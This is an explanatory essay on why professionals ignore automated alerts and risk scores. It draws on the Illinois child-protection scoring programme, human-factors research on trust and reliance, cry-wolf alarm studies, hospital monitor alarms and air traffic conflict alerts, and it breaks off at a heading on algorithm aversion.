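# Why professionals ignore unexplained automated alerts, and when they rely on decision-support tools appropriately

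## What it means to trust, follow or ignore an automated alert

An automated alert is a message that a computer system sends, unprompted, to tell a professional that a case or condition needs attention. Hospital monitors send alerts to nurses, and screening software sends them to social workers. Many alerts are based on a risk score, a number that ranks a case by its predicted chance of a given outcome. The system sends an alert when the score passes a threshold that somebody has set. Scores and alerts are both decision-support tools, which inform a decision that a person still makes. Professionals often disregard these tools. Researchers have attributed this to false alarms, lost confidence after visible mistakes, output that users cannot check, and information that frontline workers have but the tool lacks. How much missing explanations contribute is disputed, because an unexplained alert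 may also be wrong or useless.

A child-protection programme in Illinois shows how hard these causes can be to separate. In December 2017 the state's Department of Children and Family Services ended Rapid Safety Feedback, a $366,000 programme supplied by the nonprofit Eckerd Connects and its for-profit partner, Mindshare Technology. The suppliers mined the department's electronic files and gave children named in abuse allegations to its hotline a score from 1 to 100. The department publicly described the score as a rating of the child's risk of being killed or severely injured in the next two years. *DCFS says it's scrapping predictive analytics program* (Miller, 2017) excerpts a Chicago Tribune report, which found that more than 4,100 children had a rating of 90 percent or higher, and that 369 children, all under nine, had a rating of 100 percent. Caseworkers were "alarmed and overwhelmed".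 Children also continued to die with little warning from the software. One of them, 17-month-old Semaj Crosby, had been the subject of at least ten of the department's abuse investigations and had no high-risk score.

A blog post, *Flaws in stupid horrible algorithm revealed because it made numerical predictions* (2018), reproduces the Tribune's quotation from an alert that gave two children, aged one and four, a 99 percent probability of "serious harm or death in the next two years". The quoted sentence attributes the figure to the programme's metrics but gives no reason for it. Read literally, such ratings were absurd. If 4,100 children each had at least a 90 percent chance of death or severe injury within two years, some 3,700 of them would have died or been severely injured in that time. The blog post argues that the percentages were a merit of the system, because a label such as "high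 risk" would have hidden the same fault.

In a statement defending the model, Eckerd Connects said the score represented how closely a child's case matched past cases of death and severe maltreatment, and did not mean that the child would die or be severely maltreated. It admitted that the wording on the department's portal was confusing and said it had corrected the wording. It added that 4,100 cases were less than 3 percent of the more than 150,000 it had analysed over two years. It said it recommended the output for experienced reviewers trained on the model, who would then work with frontline caseworkers, rather than for the caseworkers themselves. It also blamed errors in the department's data, which the department had acknowledged.

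This is partly a fair answer, because a tool that picks out 3 percent of cases for a second look by specialists is not obviously flagging them at random. But the percentage shows only how selective the tool was, and a selective tool can still flag the wrong children. The department's director, Beverly Walker, thought this one did. She told the Tribune that the programme "didn't seem to be predicting much", the Associated Press (2017) reported. The same report mentions data-entry errors in two of the cases that the software missed, and a failure to link many children's investigations to those of their siblings or of other adults in the home.

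These reports show that caseworkers were overloaded with alerts, but they don't measure how often caseworkers ignored them. If caseworkers did ignore them, the reports can't settle why. The alerts were numerous and came without reasons, and the agency's own director considered them uninformative. Separating these possible causes requires more exact terms than "trust" and "ignoring".

### Disuse, misuse and abuse

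Much of that vocabulary comes from human-factors research, the study of how people work with machines. In *Humans and Automation*, Parasuraman and Riley (1997) distinguished the use, misuse, disuse and abuse of automation. Use means that operators choose to switch automation on or off. Misuse is overreliance, which can lead people to monitor a system badly or make biased decisions. Disuse is neglect or underuse. Abuse occurs when designers and managers automate a function, or introduce the automation, without due regard for how this affects human performance.

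Lee and See's influential review, *Trust in automation* (2004), illustrates misuse and disuse with industrial cases. In an example of misuse, the crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty failed to intervene when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Disuse occurred in paper mills, where some operators rejected automated controllers and so undermined the controllers' potential benefits.

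Disuse here means ignoring a tool that would have improved the decision, so the term implies criticism. A caseworker who deletes worthless alerts is ignoring them, but this is not disuse, and anyone who accuses her of it needs some evidence that the alerts were useful. If Walker was right about the Illinois software, that evidence did not exist. If Eckerd was right, "abuse" may fit the episode better than "misuse" or "disuse", since output that the supplier meant for trained reviewers ended up alarming frontline staff. Parasuraman and Riley add that abuse can itself promote misuse and disuse, so the cause may not lie entirely with the person who ignored the alert.

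They also write that disuse commonly follows from false alarms, which often occur because nobody considered the base rate (the share of all cases in which the condition is present) when setting the trade-off between false alarms and missed cases. When a condition is rare, even a fairly accurate detector can produce mostly false alerts. This explanation depends on alerts being wrong, so it could hold even if every alert came with a full statement of reasons.

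### Trust is an attitude and reliance is an act

Lee and See define trust as the attitude that an agent, either another person or a machine, will help achieve a person's goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Earlier writers had variously defined trust as an expectation, a willingness to act, or a state of being at risk, and Lee and See thought this inconsistency mattered. They resolved it with a framework from the psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour as far as circumstances allow. In this framework, trust is an attitude, while reliance, meaning acting on a tool's output, is a behaviour.

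Whether an operator relies on automation depends on more than trust. Lee and See mention her workload, her confidence in her own ability, whether she has time to engage the automation, and whether the effort outweighs the benefit. For example, a caseworker may think a risk score is perfectly sound but never open it because she has six visits to make before the end of the day. A campaign to build trust would not change this, because distrust is not why she ignores the score. A person may also have to rely on a system she does not greatly trust, as Raees and Papangelis (2026) point out in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*. They reviewed 22 experiments on how people use advice from artificial intelligence and concluded that ratings of trust do not show whether people rely on the advice appropriately.

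We can't reliably infer how staff use a tool from a survey that reports high confidence in it, or what they think of it from a high rate of ignored alerts.

Lee and See argue that trust guides reliance most when a system is too complex for its users to understand completely. They describe three kinds of information that trust can rest on. *Performance* is what the automation does, including its reliability, predictability and record so far. *Process* is how it works, and whether its algorithms suit the situation and make sense to the user. *Purpose* is why its designers built it, and whether people are now using it as intended.

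Staff in Illinois had poor grounds for trusting the tool's performance, process or purpose. The widely reported deaths gave them some evidence of its performance, and that evidence was bad. The quoted alert didn't explain how the tool worked. Accounts of its purpose differed, since staff could read on the portal that it forecast death or serious injury, while its supplier says it measured resemblance to old cases. Lee and See expect trust to suffer when what people infer from one kind of information conflicts with what they observe of another. They also expect trust based on only one kind to be volatile, so a worker who knows a tool only by its results has little other reason to trust it when those results disappoint. Much of the evidence for this comes from studies of trust between people, including couples and managers, and applying it to software is an analogy that needs its own tests.

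Lee and See call trust *calibrated* when it matches what the automation can do. Trust that exceeds the tool's capabilities (overtrust) leads to misuse, and trust that falls short of them (distrust) leads to disuse. The usefulness of a person's trust also depends on its resolution and specificity. Resolution is how finely trust distinguishes between levels of capability. When it is poor, a large change in what the tool can do produces only a small change in trust. Specificity is whether trust attaches to particular functions of the system and adjusts as circumstances change. A caseworker whose trust is highly specific might give weight to a score for a family with a long and accurate file, but very little to a score for a family that moved to the state last month.

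An overall level of trust in a tool, even a well-calibrated one, is not enough to decide which of its answers to accept. Someone who correctly believes that a tool is right seven times in ten still does not know which answers to reject.

### Answering an alarm and believing a silence

In research on warnings, "reliance" has a second, narrower meaning. A warning system either raises an alert or stays silent, and people may treat the two quite differently. *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings* (2001), an experimental paper, suggested that users' trust in warnings might have two dimensions, compliance and reliance. Compliance is responding when the tool raises an alert. Reliance in this sense is taking the absence of an alert to mean that nothing is wrong, and a plainer name for it is reliance on silence. In *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings*,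 Meyer developed the distinction into a general analysis of how people respond to warning systems.

Compliance with a tool's alerts and reliance on its silence can fail independently. In Illinois, staff faced more alerts than they could readily absorb, which threatened compliance. Semaj Crosby's score was missing, and taking the tool's silence as reassurance about her would have been a grave mistake, though the press reports do not claim that anyone did so. People have reason to doubt a tool's alerts after false alarms and its silence after missed cases, so it is ambiguous to say only that staff "stopped relying on the system".

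Schuler and Yang, in *Adapting to Imperfect Automation*, measured both responses in a laboratory. They asked 41 university students to keep a drifting circle centred with a joystick while also checking photographs from a simulated drone for human figures, which counted as threats. The students could see only one display at a time, so they had to stop watching the circle to check the photographs. An automated aid announced "danger" or "safe" in each of 100 ten-second trials. It was right in 21 of its 30 "danger" announcements (70 percent) and 59 of its 70 "safe" announcements (84 percent). Nobody told the students these rates, but they received feedback after every trial.

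The experiment counted only *blind* responses, in which a student went along with the aid without looking at the photographs. Between the first and last quarters of the trials, blind compliance with alarms rose from 29 to 54 percent, and blind reliance on silence rose from 44 to 65 percent. Students differed widely by the end. About 15 or 16 almost always complied blindly with alarms, and a similar number almost never did. The aid's silences were more often right than its alarms, and 20 students almost always relied on them blindly, while 6 almost never did.

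Schuler and Yang call the refusal to comply blindly "extreme disuse", a questionable label because a measure that counts only unchecked compliance doesn't distinguish between checking an alert and ignoring it. Their example of a *verified* response is a person who hears a smoke detector and looks for fire or smoke before deciding whether to leave. Such a measure would treat that person the same as someone who takes the battery out. At work the difference is large. A nurse who walks to the bed and then silences the alarm has not ignored it, though she may appear to have ignored it in a log that records only the alarm and the lack of treatment. Students who get instant feedback and have a bonus of a few dollars at stake are also in a very different position from caseworkers, who may wait years to learn whether a child came to harm, or never learn it.

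### Three ways an alert can be unexplained

"Unexplained", like "ignored", can mean several things. The alert may give no reason for this particular case, so the caseworker sees a figure of 99 percent but does not know what about the family produced it. She may not know what data the tool uses (its inputs). Or she may not know the tool's accuracy, meaning how often its alerts have proved right and how often it has missed a case it should have flagged.

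People often know what a system detects, how accurate it is or why it gave a particular result without knowing the other two. Most householders know that a smoke detector responds to smoke, but few know how often it gives false alarms. A doctor might know from published trials how accurate a blood test is, but not why it came back positive for a particular patient. In Lee and See's terms, accuracy is information about performance, while inputs and reasons are information about process.

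Illinois fell short on all these counts, in ways that would have harmed a caseworker's judgement. Without a reason, she could not compare the tool's grounds with what she had seen in the home. If she did not know the inputs, she could not tell that the software might have missed a sibling's investigation, or correct for it. The 99 percent figure looked like a measure of accuracy, but according to the supplier it measured similarity to past cases, so a caseworker who read it as accuracy was worse off than one with no figure.

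The remedies therefore differ. Giving reasons for each alert doesn't tell users how often such alerts are false, and publishing an accuracy rate doesn't help them identify which ones are false. When a study finds that users disregard "unexplained" output, readers still need to know what information was missing. Evidence that an explanation failed to help may only show that it supplied the wrong kind of information.

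None of the three makes an alert wrong, since a tool may issue a correct warning that nobody can explain. It may also give a fluent reason for a mistaken warning. If staff ignore alerts that are both unexplained and usually false, that does not show that they ignore them because the explanation is missing.

### When following a tool is appropriate

Reliance is appropriate when a person follows a tool's recommendation where it is right and overrides it, or decides against it, where it is wrong. Suppose a tool gives a yes-or-no answer in 100 cases and is right in 70. One worker always follows it, so she is right 70 times. A second worker follows 60 of the 70 right answers and overrides 25 of the 30 wrong ones, so she is right 85 times. She agrees with the tool only 65 times, including the 5 wrong answers she follows. A manager who measured only how often workers follow the tool would prefer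 the first worker, even though the second makes half as many mistakes.

Overriding the tool is not a virtue in itself. A third worker who also agrees with the tool 65 times, but decides when to agree by tossing a weighted coin, would on average follow 45.5 of its right answers and override 10.5 of its wrong ones. She would be right 56 times, well below the 70 the tool gets right on its own.

| Worker | Agrees with tool | Right answers followed (of 70) | Wrong answers overridden (of 30) | Correct decisions |
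|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always follows | 100 | 70 | 0 | 70 |
| Tells right from wrong fairly well | 65 | 60 | 25 | 85 |
| Agrees at random (average) | 65 | 45.5 | 10.5 | 56 |

A worker who agrees with the tool 65 percent of the time can make anywhere from 35 to 95 correct decisions, depending on which answers the worker rejects. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) gives a similar example, in which a tool is right two-thirds of the time, people follow it two-thirds of the time, and the final decisions can be anywhere from 33.3 to 100 percent accurate.

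The coin-tosser also shows how studies of ways to improve reliance can mislead. If she gave up her coin and always followed the tool, her expected score would rise from 56 to 70, although she would be no better at spotting its errors. Schoeffer et al., in *On the Interdependence of Reliance Behavior and Accuracy*, show more generally that when people cannot tell right recommendations from wrong ones, following more of them raises expected accuracy, provided the tool is right more often than not. An explanation that makes users follow the tool more often can therefore appear to have made them better at judging its recommendations.

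There is no agreed rate at which people should accept a tool's advice. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026) lists several signs that they accept too much, such as an acceptance rate that is higher than the tool's accuracy, or higher for incorrect suggestions than for correct ones. If a tool is right 70 percent of the time, the first sign identifies a worker who accepts every suggestion but misses one who accepts 65 percent of them at random.

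A worker can agree with a tool without relying on it. If the second worker had already reached the same view in most of the 60 cases where she followed a right answer, the tool contributed little to those decisions. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) notes that reliance cannot be inferred when a person's first judgement matches the advice, so the informative cases are those where the two differ. If the worker was right at first and the tool was wrong, she can keep her answer or wrongly change it. If she was wrong and the tool was right, she can accept the correction or wrongly reject it.

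Researchers disagree about whether to count the remaining cases, and a study's reported rate of over-reliance depends partly on that choice. Raees and Papangelis found three approaches in their 22 studies. Ten studies took the traditional view, checking only whether the person finally followed right advice and rejected wrong advice, as in the worked example above. Another ten took the "appropriateness" view, excluding cases of initial agreement and measuring how often people switched to correct advice when they began wrong and kept their own answer when they began right. The last two took the "dominance" view, assessing whether the technology's influence on the person did good or harm. If a caseworker wrongly thinks a child is safe, sees a tool give the same wrong answer, and closes the file, this counts as over-reliance under the traditional view and detrimental reliance under the dominance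 view, while the appropriateness view excludes it.

Twenty of the 22 studies used lay people or crowd workers, so even the better measures have rarely been tested on professionals. The example also counts every mistake equally, but in child protection, missing a case that ends in a child's death is worse than making a needless visit. A worker might therefore reasonably accept fewer correct decisions overall to miss fewer children in danger.

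In twenty studies, participants recorded a judgement, saw the advice and then decided again. To find out whether its staff rely on alerts appropriately, a service would need to do something similar and have some later evidence of whether the staff or the alert was right. Records of only the alert and the final action show how often staff override alerts, but not whether they were right to do so.

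## The view that alerts are ignored because most of them are false

Whether a high rate of ignored alerts reflects badly on staff depends on how many of the alerts were true. If nearly all were false, the staff may simply have learned that the tool is usually wrong. After repeated false alarms, people respond to alerts more slowly or less often, which researchers call the cry-wolf effect. The strongest version of this view treats the response as good sense, not laziness or prejudice against machines. A worker learns from experience roughly what share of the alerts are true, and stops checking them when the likely benefit of catching a real case no longer justifies the trouble. On this view, giving a reason with each alert would change her behaviour only if the reasons helped her pick out the true ones.

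### How a fairly accurate tool produces mostly false alerts

A tool's positive predictive value is the share of its alerts that are true. In a hypothetical service that screens 10,000 cases, 200 (2 percent) involve the condition it is looking for. Its tool catches 80 percent of these and wrongly flags 10 percent of the other 9,800. That makes 160 true alerts and 980 false ones, so only about 14 percent of the alerts a worker opens will be true.

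In general, if b is the base rate, h the share of true cases that the tool catches and f the share of the remaining cases that it wrongly flags, then:

positive predictive value = bh / (bh + (1 − b)f)

When the condition becomes rarer, a tool produces fewer true alerts but about as many false ones. The same tool therefore performs very differently where the condition is common than where it is rare.

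| Base rate | True cases in 10,000 | True alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2,000 | 1,600 | 800 | 67% |
| 2% | 200 | 160 | 980 | 14% |
| 0.2% | 20 | 16 | 998 | 1.6% |

Better engineering may still leave most alerts false when the events a tool detects are rare. At a base rate of 2 percent, the tool would have to cut the share of non-cases it flags from 10 percent to about 1.6 percent, without missing any more cases, to make half of its alerts true. Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba (1997) raised this problem for cars in *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems*. Cheap, reliable radars and low-noise sensors were already available, but perfect detection was still impractical, and collisions are rare.

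The developer of the invented tool can truthfully report that it catches four in five cases and wrongly flags only one in ten non-cases, while a worker can truthfully complain that its alerts are nearly always wrong. Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, assume that people who work with an alarm system form a fair picture of how often it is right when it sounds an alarm and when it stays silent, but not of its underlying detection rates. If so, the worker is judging the tool by how often its alerts are right, and the developer is judging it by its detection rates.

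A tool whose alerts are mostly false can still be useful. An alert from this tool raises the chance that a case is real from 2 percent to 14 percent, and the absence of an alert lowers it to less than half of one percent. Finding 160 true cases takes 1,140 checks with the tool and would take about 8,000 if files were opened at random. Whether those 1,140 checks are worth making depends on more than the positive predictive value.

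### When an alert is worth checking

Let p be the share of alerts that are true, c the cost of checking one, and B the benefit of catching a true case, with c and B in the same units. A check always costs c and brings the benefit B with probability p, so its expected gain is pB − c. Checking pays when that is positive:

p > c / B

With 14 percent of alerts true, checking them is worthwhile if catching a case is worth more than the effort of about seven checks. If each check takes half an hour, checking all 1,140 alerts takes 570 hours, or roughly three and a half hours for each true case. That is too long to spend finding an out-of-date address, but well worth spending to find a child in danger. Similarly, people are right to evacuate buildings for fire alarms, even though the alarms are usually false. The cry-wolf argument therefore needs more than the premise that most alerts are false.

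The burden and benefit of checking an alert are both harder to measure than the symbols suggest. The burden includes whatever the worker has to put aside to make the check, so it is greater on a busy day. The benefit includes only what the alert adds, so even a true alert brings almost none if the worker would have found the case anyway. The benefit also shrinks if a check often fails to reveal the truth, as a home visit may. And the person who makes the check is rarely the one who gains from it, so an alert can be worth checking for the agency but not for the worker. A caseworker, for example, may give up her evening to protect a child she may never meet.

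The rule also implies that if all alerts look alike, the worker should check either all of them or none, because each check has the same expected gain. Manzey and colleagues note that people who reasoned this way would show what alarm researchers call extreme responding. Matching her response rate to the share of alerts that are true is never the best choice, though it may feel like a prudent compromise. If she checks 14 percent of the 1,140 alerts at random, she makes 160 checks and catches about 22 of the 160 true cases. The table gives her net gain in units of one check.

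| Policy | Checks | True cases caught | Net gain if a catch is worth 20 checks | Net gain if a catch is worth 5 checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check every alert | 1,140 | 160 | 2,060 | −340 |
| Check 14% at random | 160 | 22 | 289 | −48 |
| Check none | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Designers usually set alert thresholds low because, as Wickens and Colcombe explain in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display*, they typically assume that a missed event is worse than a false alarm. A low threshold flags more true cases, but staff may find fewer of them if they ignore most alerts. Suppose a higher threshold let the invented tool catch only 60 percent of true cases while wrongly flagging 1.5 percent of the rest. It would raise 120 true alerts and 147 false ones. If staff checked all of these, but only 14 percent of the alerts from the more sensitive version,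 they would find 120 cases with the higher threshold and 22 with the lower one.

### What people do in laboratories

The theory predicts that responses will weaken as the share of true alerts, called the positive predictive value, falls. Getty and colleagues (1995) tested how fast people responded to warnings with different positive predictive values. According to Manzey and colleagues' account of the study, most responses were quick when at least 39 percent of warnings were true, but responses clearly shifted to slow ones at 25 percent, the lowest value tested.

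This finding supports the cry-wolf effect but also limits it. People still responded quickly when 39 percent of warnings were true and about three in five were false. They slowed down only when about three in four were false, and many working systems have a higher rate of false alerts than that.

In *Human Probability Matching Behavior In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) interrupted 138 undergraduates during a demanding task with alarms, of which 25, 50 or 75 percent were true, and measured whether they responded. The alarms also varied in urgency, with green, yellow and red lights and sounds from civilian aircraft cockpits. About 90 percent of the students matched their response rate to the expected share of true alarms, which is called probability matching. The other 10 percent or so responded to all the alarms or none.

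Bliss's doctoral dissertation at the University of Central Florida, *The Cry-Wolf Phenomenon* (1993), also describes 138 students and the same 90–10 split, so the two works appear to report one experiment and shouldn't count as independent findings. Bliss also reports that the urgency of an alarm and the difficulty of the main task changed response rates modestly but significantly. The checking rule predicts roughly this, since urgency affects the benefit of responding and difficulty affects how much responding disrupts the main task.

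The rule does not predict probability matching. Like the worker who tossed a coin to decide when to agree with a tool, someone who matches makes fewer correct decisions than she could. When three-quarters of alarms are true and she answers three-quarters of them at random, she is right 62.5 percent of the time, against 75 percent if she answered every one. Manzey and colleagues suggest that people who match are reluctant to ignore alarms altogether, so they compromise. Matching may have some value outside the laboratory, where a tool can improve after an update and a person who never answers its alerts will not find out.

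People may even ignore too few alarms. In the production-control experiment that first suggested separating compliance from reliance, Meyer found that students only partly adjusted to the validity of the warnings. They kept responding to invalid warnings throughout the experiment, and found them especially hard to ignore when the display integrated them with continuous information about the process. Together, these experiments give good support to the claim that people learn from false alarms, but weaker support to the claim that they respond sensibly to what they have learned.

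### Whether false alarms also damage trust in silence

A tool that raises many false alarms can still be very reliable when it stays silent. The hypothetical tool is silent in 8,860 cases and right in all but 40 of them. A worker who discounts its alerts therefore has no reason to worry more about the cases it doesn't flag, and a purely rational cry-wolf effect would reduce compliance with alerts without affecting reliance on silence.

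Dixon, Wickens and McCarley tested this with 32 students at the University of Illinois in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (2006), a technical report that became a journal article in 2007. Each student used a joystick to keep a drifting ball on target while watching a gauge, and pressed a key if the reading left a permitted range. The researchers made the gauge hard to read and changed the range every 30 seconds. The reading left the range, which counted as a failure, in 40 of the 80 experimental trials. One group had no aid, and a second had an aid that made no errors. The third group's aid announced all 40 failures but also gave 32 false alarms. The fourth group's aid gave no false alarms but missed 32 of the failures.

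False alarms slowed students' responses to true ones. Students with the false-alarm-prone aid took 1.69 seconds to respond to a true alarm, compared with 0.41 seconds for those with the perfect aid and 0.37 for those with the aid that missed failures. But they did not ignore the alarms. They agreed with 93 percent of the true alarms and only 35 percent of the false ones, which they could hardly have done without looking at the gauge. Dixon and colleagues infer that they were double-checking. Even so, they were worse at telling failures from normal readings than students who had no aid.

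More surprisingly, the students' control of the ball suffered even while the aid was silent. This aid never missed a failure, so they could safely have ignored the gauge until the aid sounded. Dixon and colleagues concluded that false alarms had reduced both compliance and reliance on silence. Misses, by contrast, reduced reliance on silence but had no detectable effect on compliance.

The false-alarm result calls for caution because the false-alarm-prone aid sounded in 72 of 80 trials, so a student who glanced at the gauge early may have been preparing for an alarm that was almost certain to come. Dixon and colleagues consider this possibility but point out that such preparation should have made responses faster, and they were slower. They also suggest that false alarms are more noticeable than misses, so people come to regard the whole system as error-prone without considering what kind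 of error it makes.

Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler (2012), in *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance*, removed some of these difficulties. Sixty students at Ben-Gurion University searched blurred grids of digits for the number 3. Before each grid in the aided blocks, a red cue indicated "threat" or a green cue indicated "no threat". Neither kind of cue was perfect, and students learned after every answer whether they had been right, so both kinds of error were visible. In two of the groups, green cues were right 90 percent of the time, but red cues were right 95 percent of the time in one and 75 percent in the other. Students relied on green cues when red cues were 95 percent accurate, but showed no reliance on them when red cues were 75 percent accurate. Varying the accuracy of the green cues had no detectable effect on how students responded to red ones.

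So false alarms can affect how people respond to an aid's silence even when the aid isn't unusual and its misses are easy to see. But the cry-wolf view can't easily explain another result from the same experiment. In every group, even the one whose red cues were right 95 percent of the time, students would have done better by following the cues alone than they did by combining the cues with their own inspection of the pictures. Frequent false alarms were not the reason students in that group gave the cues too little weight.

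Wickens and Colcombe's results suggest the opposite about periods when the alert is silent. Student pilots did a tracking task analogous to flying while an imperfect alert helped them watch for aircraft on a collision course. The basic two-state alert made 20 errors over 80 aircraft in each of two experiments, with 10 misses and 10 false alerts in the first and 4 misses and 16 false alerts in the second. With more false alerts, pilots complied less, as expected, but they tracked better and detected conflicts more accurately.

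The experiments can be reconciled by comparing the share of alerts that were true. In Wickens and Colcombe's cockpit study, that share fell only from 78 to 72 percent, and the pilots got fewer misses. In Dixon and colleagues' false-alarm group, it was 56 percent, but half of all trials contained a failure, so an alarm gave students almost no new information. A few more false alerts may be acceptable if they mean fewer misses, while a great many can make the aid worse than none. However, Wickens and Colcombe varied the threshold only between their two experiments, so some other difference between them may have contributed to the results.

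Distrust of one aid may also spread to others. *System-wide trust* is the idea that people judge a set of aids as a whole rather than one by one. *Using System-Wide Trust Theory to Reveal the Contagion Effects* (2013) reported contagion effects of both false alarms and misses on compliance and reliance in a simulated aviation task. If this also happens at work, bad alerts from one device may make a nurse slower to respond to a better one.

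Generalising distrust from one alert to another is sometimes reasonable. Two alerts that draw on the same faulty records are likely to fail together, so errors in one are evidence against the other. But it is a mistake to discount an independent and reliable aid because other aids are unreliable, which is a failure of what Lee and See call specificity. Performance on a second task can also fall without distrust having spread. Dixon and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which people had an unreliable aid for finding targets and a perfectly reliable one for monitoring gauges. False alarms disrupted the concurrent task at least as much as misses did, but this could be because people who were busy re-examining false alarms had less attention for anything else.

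### Hospital alarms

Hospital monitors are a good place to look for the cry-wolf effect because few of their alarms matter. *Improving the Safety, Effectiveness, and Efficiency of Clinical Alarm Systems* cites research in which 86 to 99.5 percent of monitor alarms were false. It also cites an average of 150 to 400 alarms per patient per day in intensive care, or about one every four to ten minutes.

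"False" is imprecise here, because a monitor may correctly detect a drop in oxygen that corrects itself before anyone could act. For this reason, Bonafide, Lin and colleagues (2015), in *Association between exposure to non-actionable physiologic monitor alarms and response time*, avoided the terms "true" and "false" and asked whether an alarm was actionable. Their article cites earlier findings that over 90 percent of alarms in paediatric intensive care, and over 70 percent in adult intensive care, were not relevant to the patient's safety. The checking rule depends on the share of alarms that are actionable rather than the share that are accurate, since an accurate alarm that calls for no action brings no benefit.

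Bonafide and colleagues then studied nurses in a children's hospital and found that those who had recently been exposed to more non-actionable alarms took longer to respond to later alarms from the same patients. This is the cry-wolf pattern, observed in professionals at work. But they called the study exploratory and acknowledged that the sample was too small for multivariable modelling, which would have let them adjust for several other influences at once. A hectic shift, for example, might lead to both more alarms and slower responses, even if the nurses' opinion of the alarms never changed.

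A later study, published in *JAMA Pediatrics*, analysed 551 hours of video of 38 nurses and 100 children on a hospital medical unit. Of the 11,745 alarms, 50 (one in 235) were actionable, as Becker's Hospital Review reported, and the adjusted median response time was 10.4 minutes. If going to the bedside takes two minutes, a nurse who answered every alarm at once would spend almost eight hours walking for each alarm that required action. An actionable alarm on a children's ward might still justify that time, but no ward could staff it, and it is hard to call a nurse negligent for finishing her current task first.

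Slow or missing responses also have other explanations. *The heuristics of nurse responsiveness to critical patient monitor and ventilator alarms*, a study of a neonatal intensive care unit with private rooms, found that nurses were already in the room during 35 percent of critical alarms. The care they were giving probably set off many of those alarms, as can happen when moving a baby disturbs a sensor. Such alarms can look unanswered in a log.

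The presence of parents also seems to affect how quickly nurses respond, though not consistently. The neonatal study cites a children's hospital where nurses responded faster when parents were absent, possibly because they expected parents to call for help when they were there. In the neonatal unit, however, many nurses reported responding faster when parents were present. Neither pattern has much to do with how often the alarms are false.

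Training may also have some effect. *Effectiveness of application of a manual for improvement of alarms management* reports that nurses in intensive care responded ineffectively to 61.1 percent of alarms before an intervention based on a manual, and to 53.06 percent afterwards. An ineffective response could mean silencing the alarm, delaying, ignoring it, or turning it off without investigating the cause. The drop suggests that some neglect isn't a fixed response to false alarms. But the measure counts delays and deactivated alarms together, whether or not the patient needed help, so it can't distinguish sensible from dangerous neglect.

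Medication alerts raise the same difficulty. Prescribing software may warn a doctor that two drugs interact, and she may override the warning because the patient has taken both safely for years, or because she has already ordered the blood test that would detect a problem. She may also override it without reading it, and an override rate does not distinguish between these cases.

These clinical examples help separate the effect of false alerts from the effect of unexplained ones. A bedside monitor normally shows which vital sign has crossed which limit, and an interaction warning names the drugs. Both give a reason for the alert, and the user knows at least some of the inputs. If clinicians still ignore them, a missing reason can't be the main cause. The nurse has no indication that a given alarm is the one in 235.

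*The influence of distraction and driving context on driver response*, a driving-simulator study of collision warnings by Lees and Lee, distinguishes false alarms from unnecessary alarms. A false alarm is a random activation that corresponds to no threat and that the driver cannot interpret. An unnecessary alarm occurs when the algorithm classes a situation as hazardous and the driver does not. Both reduce the positive predictive value, but only false alarms baffle the driver. If an experiment uses random false alarms, its alerts are therefore inexplicable as well as wrong, and researchers may attribute to error an effect that partly comes from bafflement.

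### Air traffic controllers and the missing cry-wolf effect

The cry-wolf effect should also be strong in air traffic control, where controllers receive many unnecessary conflict alerts, which warn that two aircraft may come too close together. Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008), in *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments*, estimated that 62 percent of conflict alerts and 91 percent of minimum-altitude warnings were unnecessary in facilities that handle aircraft en route. In terminal facilities, the figures were 44 and 61 percent. Allendoerfer, Friedman-Berg and Pai (2007) reported in *Human factors analysis of safety alerts in air traffic control* that controllers did not respond to most alerts, many of which were very brief.

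The 2008 estimates rest partly on how often and when controllers responded, so it would be circular to use them as evidence that controllers have learned to ignore the system because its alerts are unnecessary. A better test is whether controllers neglect true alerts.

Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009) ran that test in *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*. They used radar tracks around 497 conflict alerts at five facilities to determine whether each alert was true, whether an aircraft changed course in response, how long the controller took, and whether the aircraft came closer than the rules allow. They found that 47 percent of the alerts were false. But facilities with higher rates of false alerts did not have more missed or delayed responses to true ones, or more losses of separation between aircraft, so the cry-wolf effect appeared to be absent.

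The most likely explanation is that controllers often did not need the alerts. In the same data, they often acted before the alert because they were already watching the traffic and had seen the conflict coming. Their response to a true conflict therefore did not depend much on their opinion of the alerts, and false alerts could lower that opinion without doing visible harm. This fits the checking rule, in which the benefit of an alert is only what it adds to what the worker already knows. The study is also weaker evidence that controllers trusted the alerts than it may seem, because a controller who distrusted the system but watched her radar closely would produce the same record.

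Other features of the work probably helped. A little over half of the alerts were true, which is well above the level at which Getty and colleagues' participants still responded quickly. Glancing at the radar takes only a moment, whereas missing a real conflict could lead to a collision. And a controller who sees two aircraft converging, but knows that one is about to turn, can tell why the system raised an alert she didn't need. Many of the false alerts may have been merely unnecessary, in Lees and Lee's terms. Wickens and colleagues' result can't show how much each of these features contributed.

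A comparison across five facilities could also miss a modest effect, and it can't show what happens when almost no alerts are true. *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers' situation awareness* (2024) describes such a case. Over eleven months, a system covering upper airspace in West Africa generated 315 short-term conflict alerts, and expert reviewers classed 313 of them as false, which left about one true alert every five or six months.

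## The view that people abandon a tool after seeing it make mistakes

Controllers who expected little from the West African system's alerts would have been judging it fairly by its record, but some researchers think people often judge tools more harshly than their records warrant. On this view, someone who sees a tool make a mistake loses too much confidence in it and stays wary even after engineers have fixed the fault. She then rejects a tool that would have improved her decisions, which is disuse in the strict sense. Psychologists call this algorithm aversion when the tool is an algorithm that outperforms human judgement and she still prefers the human.

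A sensible user should think somewhat less of a tool after it makes an error, so a fall in use does not establish that people overreact. To show that they do, researchers need to know how accurate the tool is and how accurate people are without it, and then find that people still choose the less accurate of the two. They can set up this comparison in a laboratory, but a working service may have neither figure.

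### How one mistake can lead to lasting disuse

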